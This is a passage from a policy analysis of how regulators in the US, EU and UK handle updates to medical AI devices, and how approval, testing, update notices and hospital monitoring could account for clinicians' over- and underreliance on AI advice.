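The FDA recommends that the labelling of a device with a plan for updates state that the device uses machine learning and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. In Reich and colleagues' experiments, laypeople trusted an algorithm more when its name included "machine learning", although the FDA's wording is closer to a warning than a promise of improvement. Nobody seems to have tested how clinicians respond to this wording. It would also appear on devices that never change, since makers don't have to carry out the updates they plan.

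After an update, the labelling should summarise the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how the maker carried it out. The FDA advises against describing unreleased changes, because this could mislead users about the version they are using. Its checklist also covers whether users will see the version number beside the output, can read the new labelling before the update and can refuse the update. Offering all three would prevent some of the unnoticed changes that Mohanty and colleagues studied.

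The recommended notices from makers to users cover differences in performance and known problems that the update has fixed, but they have no separate item for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A doctor might learn that the detector now handles scarred lungs better without learning that it has begun to miss pneumonia behind the heart.

The checklist goes further on monitoring, with questions about how the maker will track misdiagnoses that are partly due to the device, even if they do not count as adverse events, and whether the maker can restore an earlier version. These misdiagnoses would include cases in which a doctor accepted wrong advice from the device. To count them, the maker would need to know the true diagnosis and what the doctor had seen.

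### Devices built on generative AI

Plans with a short list of testable changes suit an image classifier better than a language model whose vendor may alter it at any time. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

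Few such devices exist so far. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps device makers win clearance, mentions one possible exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

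The FDA proposes to grade the risk of each software function by what it does and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would be low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would be high risk, even though the software only gives information. Software that acts under a clinician's supervision would be rated lower risk than software that acts alone.

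*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this to the standard method of multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, with less human oversight making harm more probable. But oversight reduces the risk only if clinicians reject wrong outputs, which the physicians who used CORA often failed to do. The proposed grid accounts for how much damage reliance could do, but does not measure how often clinicians would rely on a wrong answer.

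Before release, makers would test these devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) also makes this comparison. Makers would start with large sets of benchmark questions about safety, clinical knowledge and consistency. According to Innolitics, the benchmarks also cover automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, under communication. A benchmark could detect overconfident wording, but it could not show whether a doctor believed it.

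Makers would then confirm the results in one of five ways:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it in the background without showing clinicians its output
- testing it with actors playing patients
- having clinicians judge its answers
- conducting a prospective study

The first two methods can't measure clinicians' reliance because no clinician uses the advice. Asking clinicians to judge answers comes closer to measuring it, but doctors asked to look for mistakes may be more careful than doctors with many patients waiting. A prospective study could measure reliance if doctors recorded their opinions before seeing the advice, but the FDA suggests that such a study might not be necessary for every device.

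The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift. Innolitics strongly favours this trade because monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, while a study before release covers only one version at one time. The trade would also save its clients money. Lenz is more doubtful, because the FDA has offered similar trades before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She also points out that existing quality rules require makers to recheck a product when they change its design, but a generative system's performance can drift without any deliberate change.

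None of the suggested forms of monitoring would detect a change in the doctors. A reviewer who sees only the device's output cannot tell whether a doctor accepted it, so a steady error rate could conceal growing overreliance. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a separate request for comment from September 2025, in which the agency also asked how users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time.

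An outside vendor may change its model without the device maker knowing. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for testing the finished product. It asks what contracts or technical controls would help makers detect and respond to a vendor's update, and proposes that vendors could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to be told of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

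Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The government says it will next use the responses to develop guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, as it was after the 2019 paper.

### Advice that is not a device

The discussion paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. US law excludes some decision support software for health professionals, and the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. To qualify for the exclusion, software must use medical information without analysing images or signals, and must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

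The pneumonia detector fails this test because it analyses X-rays. A language model that read a patient's written notes and suggested diagnoses, with reasons and sources, might pass. If it did, its maker could retrain it or switch to another vendor's model without a change control plan or an application. In the January 2026 guidance, the FDA also said that it did not intend to enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise passes the test.

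Reliance is thus part of the legal definition, but the test concerns the software's purpose and what it displays. Makers do not have to show that doctors check the reasons it gives. CORA displayed its sources, but doctors still followed some of its wrong answers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both AI systems that keep learning and overreliance on AI. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device rules require an independent body to assess the device. That includes most diagnostic AI.

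Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the maker determined those changes in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the maker planned in that assessment, so scheduled retraining can be exempt too. This resembles the American plan, but the Act itself has nothing like the FDA's detailed checklist.

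Under Article 15(4), makers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence those systems' future inputs. A pneumonia detector that learned from diagnoses it had influenced would create such a feedback loop. The article is about the system, but to comply, a maker would need to know how often doctors accept the system's errors.

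Article 14(4) requires makers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A maker might try to comply with a warning or a training module, but the article does not require testing whether either reduces overreliance. Awareness may not be enough. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, even feedback after every case did not teach clinicians to reject most wrong recommendations. The provision on automation bias also leaves out underreliance, which was the larger problem among the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied.

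As adopted, the Act applied these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed that most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. On either timetable, makers of diagnostic AI did not yet have to comply in December 2026.

### The United Kingdom

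The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has relied more on shared principles and trials of possible rules. In 2023 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for change control plans. Plans should stay within the device's original purpose, reflect its risks, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover its whole life. Since 2024 the MHRA has also run the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators work through the difficulties of particular AI products before the agency finalises its rules.

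The same three regulators had gone further on reliance in 2021, in their principles for good machine learning practice. When a person uses a model's output, they recommended focusing on how well the person and the AI perform together, rather than on the model alone. For an update, that would mean testing the new pneumonia detector with doctors who were used to the old one. But the principles are not binding, and a maker can follow the FDA's recommendations for a change control plan without running this test.

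## How could approval and update rules take account of reliance?

Suppose the maker of a pneumonia detector raises its accuracy from 85% to 90% and tells doctors that the product learns. Doctors used to accept 40% of its wrong answers and now accept 80%. In every other case they reach the right diagnosis. For every 100 X-rays, the detector's wrong answers fall from 15 to 10, but the doctors' wrong diagnoses rise from six to eight.

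These figures are illustrative, and no experiment has shown that labelling an AI as learning makes clinicians accept twice as much wrong advice. But a regulator that tested only the model would approve this update as an improvement. With these error rates, the update does harm if clinicians accept more than 60% of the new version's wrong advice.

The example assumes that doctors never reject a right answer, and the result can change if they do. Suppose they wrongly rejected 10% of the old version's right answers and reject only 2% of the new version's:

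| Per 100 X-rays | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 14.5 | 9.8 |

Now the update helps patients, even though doctors accept more wrong advice. A rule aimed only at overreliance would block it, so any test needs to cover how doctors respond to both right and wrong advice.

### Testing clinicians and AI together

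A good model often helps clinicians less than one would expect from its own score. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

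*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends comparing physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, rather than comparing AI with physicians. In 2020, Gerke, Babic and colleagues argued more broadly that the FDA should take a "system view" that includes the workflow and human decisions, according to *Beyond the Algorithm*, an ArentFox Schiff article on competition written by a health lawyer and a healthcare investor.

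Researchers usually test clinicians with AI in a reader study, where clinicians diagnose past cases with and without the AI's help. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* recommends that such studies report the number of readers and their experience, how the researchers chose the cases, the order of the readings and the time between them. To measure reliance, the AI's maker would also need some readings in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

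Suppose 20 doctors each read 100 X-rays with a detector that is right 90% of the time. They would see wrong advice 200 times. If they accepted it in 40% of those readings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%, and the range would be wider because readings by the same doctor tend to be similar. A study of this size could easily detect a jump to 80% but could miss a rise to 45%.

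The approach in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI would partly account for reliance. MedTech Dive reported that the agency would evaluate the final version that users see. That would include the interface and the wording of the advice, but whether it also captured doctors' responses would depend on the test method. A test that runs the device in the background, without showing doctors its advice, can't measure reliance. It can show how often doctors and the AI disagree and which of them is right, and those results set limits on how much good or harm reliance could do.

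Companies disagree with some reformers about how much reliance should affect approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, accepts that reliance matters for validation, monitoring and the amount of evidence a maker should provide, but argues that it should not by itself determine a device's legal class or route to market. The Chamber also warns that sharp lines between categories would encourage makers to design products to fit a category instead of to address the risks.

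Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, thinks the existing routes are wrong for medical AI. By Kim's count, 96% of AI devices reached the market through 510(k). Kim suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new centre for it. A drug-style trial would automatically capture the effects of reliance if it measured outcomes for patients whose doctors used the AI. But it would take much longer than a reader study, and the maker might replace the model before the results arrived.

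### Repeating the test after a large update

Experiments on incompatible updates suggest that doctors should be retested with a device after each large update, but no regulator seems to have proposed this. According to Innolitics, the closest official idea is in the FDA's discussion paper, where the maker of a modified device could repeat the benchmarks the original version passed. A small group of doctors could also repeat part of the reader study.

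Such a rule would need to define "large", and the change in accuracy is a poor measure. An update that fixes 10 errors per 100 X-rays and introduces 10 others leaves accuracy unchanged but reverses a fifth of the yes-or-no answers. The share of test cases on which the old and new versions disagree would be a better measure, and the maker could calculate it without involving doctors.

The test could then concentrate on those disagreements. If the versions disagree on 20% of X-rays, a doctor would have to read 150 randomly chosen ones to see about 30 disagreements. A set of 60 X-rays, half of them disagreements, would provide as many. The other half would keep doctors from assuming that the update had changed the advice in every case. Analysts would have to adjust the results to match the normal mix of patients.

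The readers should be doctors who have used the old version for months, because new recruits would have no habits from it. They should also get the same update notice as other users, since the notice may affect how much they rely on the new version.

This test could discourage makers from updating a model even as its accuracy drifts. Raz and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment already deters retraining, and a compulsory reader test would be a further deterrent. Exempting updates that change few answers would help, but makers might then split one large update into several small ones. Comparing each version with the last one that doctors had tested would prevent this.

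### A limit on new errors

A change protocol could also set a minimum compatibility score, so that a new version had to keep most of the old version's right answers. This too is an inference from Bansal and colleagues' experiments with laypeople. The requirement would add little work, because makers that follow the FDA's advice already compare each new version with the previous one. They would only have to compare the answers case by case as well as the overall scores.

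The test set would have to be large. If the old version got 170 of 200 cases right and the new one kept 95% of those right answers, the true compatibility could plausibly be between about 92% and 98%. To estimate it to within one percentage point, the maker would need about 1,800 cases that the old version got right.

A single minimum for compatibility could also block a useful safety fix. Suppose a manufacturer makes its pneumonia detector more sensitive because it misses too many cases. The new version catches five more cases per 1,000 patients but wrongly flags 20 healthy people whom the old version had cleared. These false alarms lower compatibility, though many doctors would welcome the change. Separate limits for newly missed disease and new false alarms would handle this case better.

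New errors can add up over successive updates, just as small losses of sensitivity can, even if new successes keep the system's accuracy constant. For a system that learns continuously, a limit would therefore have to apply to the total change since doctors last received a clear account of its weaknesses.

Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee safe reliance. In the opening example, the new version could have kept every right answer the old one gave and still led to harm, because the harm came entirely from doctors being more willing to accept the remaining errors.

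### Notices and claims about learning

An update notice could tell doctors which cases the new version handles worse. It could read, "Version 4 finds more pneumonia in patients with scarred lungs. It missed six pneumonias behind the heart that version 3 found in the same 1,000 test X-rays." Showing a few of those X-rays with both versions' answers would make the notice easier to apply.

*Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* recommends something similar for AI models generally: a fact sheet with known limitations, performance in different subgroups and criteria for discontinuing use. The fact sheet could easily also cover differences between versions. The evidence that this would improve decisions comes from laypeople. For example, Solomon and colleagues' participants chose better between two versions after seeing where the two differed most.

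In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked which design features, training and communication strategies had worked best for keeping use safe "as systems evolve". Makers could help answer that by randomly assigning hospitals to receive either a general or a specific notice about an update, then comparing how doctors handled the affected cases. A specific notice takes little work to write once the maker has compared the versions. The main drawback is that notices demand doctors' attention, and doctors may start ignoring them if they arrive every week.

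Makers can't describe changes they don't know about. Innolitics notes that the confidential files the FDA proposes for language models could include vendors' commitments to give notice of updates, but vendors would have limited incentive to file them.

Rules could also restrict claims that a product "learns". Experiments suggest that such claims can make laypeople more willing to use an algorithm, so the maker of a frozen model could use them to gain unwarranted reliance. A regulator might allow the claim only if the marketed system changes in response to new data and the maker can show that past changes improved it. The case for this rule is inferred from the experiments on laypeople, and nobody has shown that the claim affects clinicians' diagnoses. In the closest studies, describing advice as coming from an AI or from a more accurate tool did not significantly change their diagnoses.

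The restriction would have to allow honest warnings. Doctors who read that "this software may change after updates" have a reason to stay alert, whereas they may relax if they read that it "keeps getting better." A maker that wanted to advertise progress could give the date of the last retraining and the accuracy before and after it. Even a well-supported claim could lead doctors to accept more wrong advice, so a reliance test would still be needed.

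### Staged release

Makers could release updates in stages. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* quotes an expert who wants oversight of generative AI to resemble clinicians' training, with structured evaluation, supervised use and regular recertification. For an update, supervised use could mean running the new version for a few weeks without showing clinicians its advice, then giving it to a few hospitals that check its advice closely, and only then to the rest.

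If the maker randomly chose the order in which hospitals received the new version and its notice, the hospitals still waiting would serve as a comparison group. The maker could then attribute any difference in how often doctors accepted right and wrong advice to the new version and its notice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend staggered starts for similar reasons in trials of AI assistance.

Delaying a good update harms patients. If a hospital reads 500 X-rays a week and an update would prevent one wrong diagnosis per 100, waiting eight weeks leads to 40 avoidable errors. If the update instead resembles the one in the opening example, it adds two errors per 100, or 10 a week, and waiting prevents 80 errors over the eight weeks. On these invented figures, delaying updates prevents more errors than it causes only if more than a third of updates are harmful.

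A staged release is easier to justify if a simultaneous one would hide the problem. With no hospital left on the old version, staff might take a year to discover that diagnoses had become worse, and waiting would have prevented 520 errors instead of 80. The delay would then be worthwhile if as few as one update in 14 did harm. The argument for staging is therefore strongest when the early hospitals measure reliance, and weak when they only use the product for eight weeks and report no complaints.

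Urgent fixes need a faster route. If a detector has begun to miss obvious pneumonias, its maker should be able to replace it everywhere at once and test doctors' responses afterwards. Regulators would have to define "urgent" narrowly, or makers could use this route for any update.

### Monitoring reliance in use

Reliance may change after the last test, so some measurement has to happen in hospitals. The FDA acknowledged in its 2025 request that tests on past data and static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) summarises a report that recommends new tools for measuring AI's effectiveness in clinical settings.

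To monitor acceptance of right and wrong advice, a hospital needs four pieces of information about each sampled case: the doctor's provisional diagnosis, the AI's answer and version number, the doctor's final diagnosis, and a later diagnosis from an independent source. Sampling limits the extra work, but wrong advice is rare, so a sample contains few cases of it. In 1,000 sampled cases, an AI that is 90% accurate gives 100 wrong answers, and the doctor's first diagnosis might be right in 70 of them. If doctors gave up 40% of those 70 diagnoses, the hospital's estimate of that percentage would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

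Twenty hospitals could reduce the margin to less than three points by pooling such samples. Raz and colleagues recommend shared data registries in which makers, hospitals, patient groups and independent auditors monitor systems together, although they don't specify measures of reliance. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, also favours distributed data networks, along with existing safety processes, to keep monitoring affordable. The pooled results would still need to be broken down by hospital, because one hospital could have a serious problem while the others were fine.

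Kim is sceptical about shifting the burden from testing before release to surveillance afterwards, because that approach depends on good monitoring and prompt intervention, and Kim argues that the FDA's record on both is poor. Still, there is some reason to watch new products closely. *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a study of AI devices cleared by November 2024, in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices as a whole. Recalls usually concern faults in a product, so a harmful change in how doctors used it would probably not lead to one.

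### Would the tests be worth the burden?

Reader studies can misrepresent practice, since doctors may take more care when they know that someone will check their answers. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* finds the same weakness in the established usability rules for medical devices, which focus mainly on laboratory settings. In the meta-analysis of 52 studies, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked one after the other. A study that always required clinicians to give an opinion before seeing the AI's output could therefore test a different way of working from the one a hospital would use.

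This objection weakens claims about exact rates more than it weakens comparisons. A reader study might find that doctors accept 20% of wrong advice when doctors in a busy emergency department accept 40%. But if doctors in the study accept much more wrong advice after an update, those in the department may well do so too. Comparisons can also fail, for instance if tired doctors respond to a reassuring notice that careful volunteers ignore. Monitoring a few hospitals after release would show how well the reader study predicted behaviour there.

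Extra tests would also burden small companies more than large ones. *Beyond the Algorithm* cites industry estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security costs, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. Innolitics warns that the cost of gathering evidence before release can bankrupt such companies before they have any revenue. Large makers can spread the cost of a panel of doctors over many products.

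Shared testing could reduce this disadvantage. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test data and do parts of an assessment. Such an organisation could also keep a standing panel of clinicians and test several makers' updates in one session. Larger companies' devices are not necessarily safer. In the recall study, publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of recall events, though their products may have been more widely used.

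### Oversight by hospitals

Reliance depends on the hospital as well as the product. In their ongoing fieldwork, Raz and colleagues found that teams with formal protocols were more likely to build an AI tool into their work, for example by letting it send stroke alerts. Where staff coordinated informally, they might avoid some of a tool's features. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites studies of AI for diabetic eye disease in which the clinic's workflow, environment and staff roles affected performance. Results from a maker's test at five hospitals may therefore be weak evidence of what will happen at a sixth.

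For that reason, some experts want hospitals to do more of the checking. One interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends a hospital unit that governs how staff acquire, validate, monitor and retire AI tools, and regards validation on local patients as non-negotiable, citing Epic's sepsis model. Raz and colleagues add that hospitals should evaluate how teams work with AI and report their findings to developers. Hospitals can also oversee software that device rules don't cover. Goodman and Morgan (2026) point out in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that the FDA relaxed its requirements for clinical decision support in January 2026, so the amount of such software may be growing.

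Many hospitals already have a committee that could test clinicians' reliance on AI. *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of responding healthcare organisations had an AI committee. But a committee may have no one to analyse reliance data. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, concludes that a few well-resourced institutions have most of the capacity to oversee AI. Yet 59% of small hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 96% of large ones. If each hospital had to test reliance for itself, many small ones would either skip the test or give up the tool.

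Provider groups also resist taking on the responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they are lobbying the FDA to hold makers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The groups have an interest in shifting responsibility to makers, since US clinicians can face malpractice claims even when they follow AI advice in good faith. They are right that a hospital can't compare two versions of a model it has never had access to, but a maker can't see a doctor's first opinion unless the hospital records it. A workable rule would probably require makers to supply version histories, case-by-case comparisons and specific notices, and ask hospitals to collect a sample of decisions, with help for those that couldn't afford it.

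A hospital that builds its own model is both its maker and its user. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

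An academic centre would be a good place to measure reliance, because it could link each version of the model to its own doctors' decisions and its patients' later diagnoses. Congress could make such monitoring a condition of lighter regulation. Because the centre would be judging its own product, an outside body should be able to inspect the records. If a community hospital later adopted the model, the model would need a new test with the hospital's staff, because they would not have worked alongside the people who built it.
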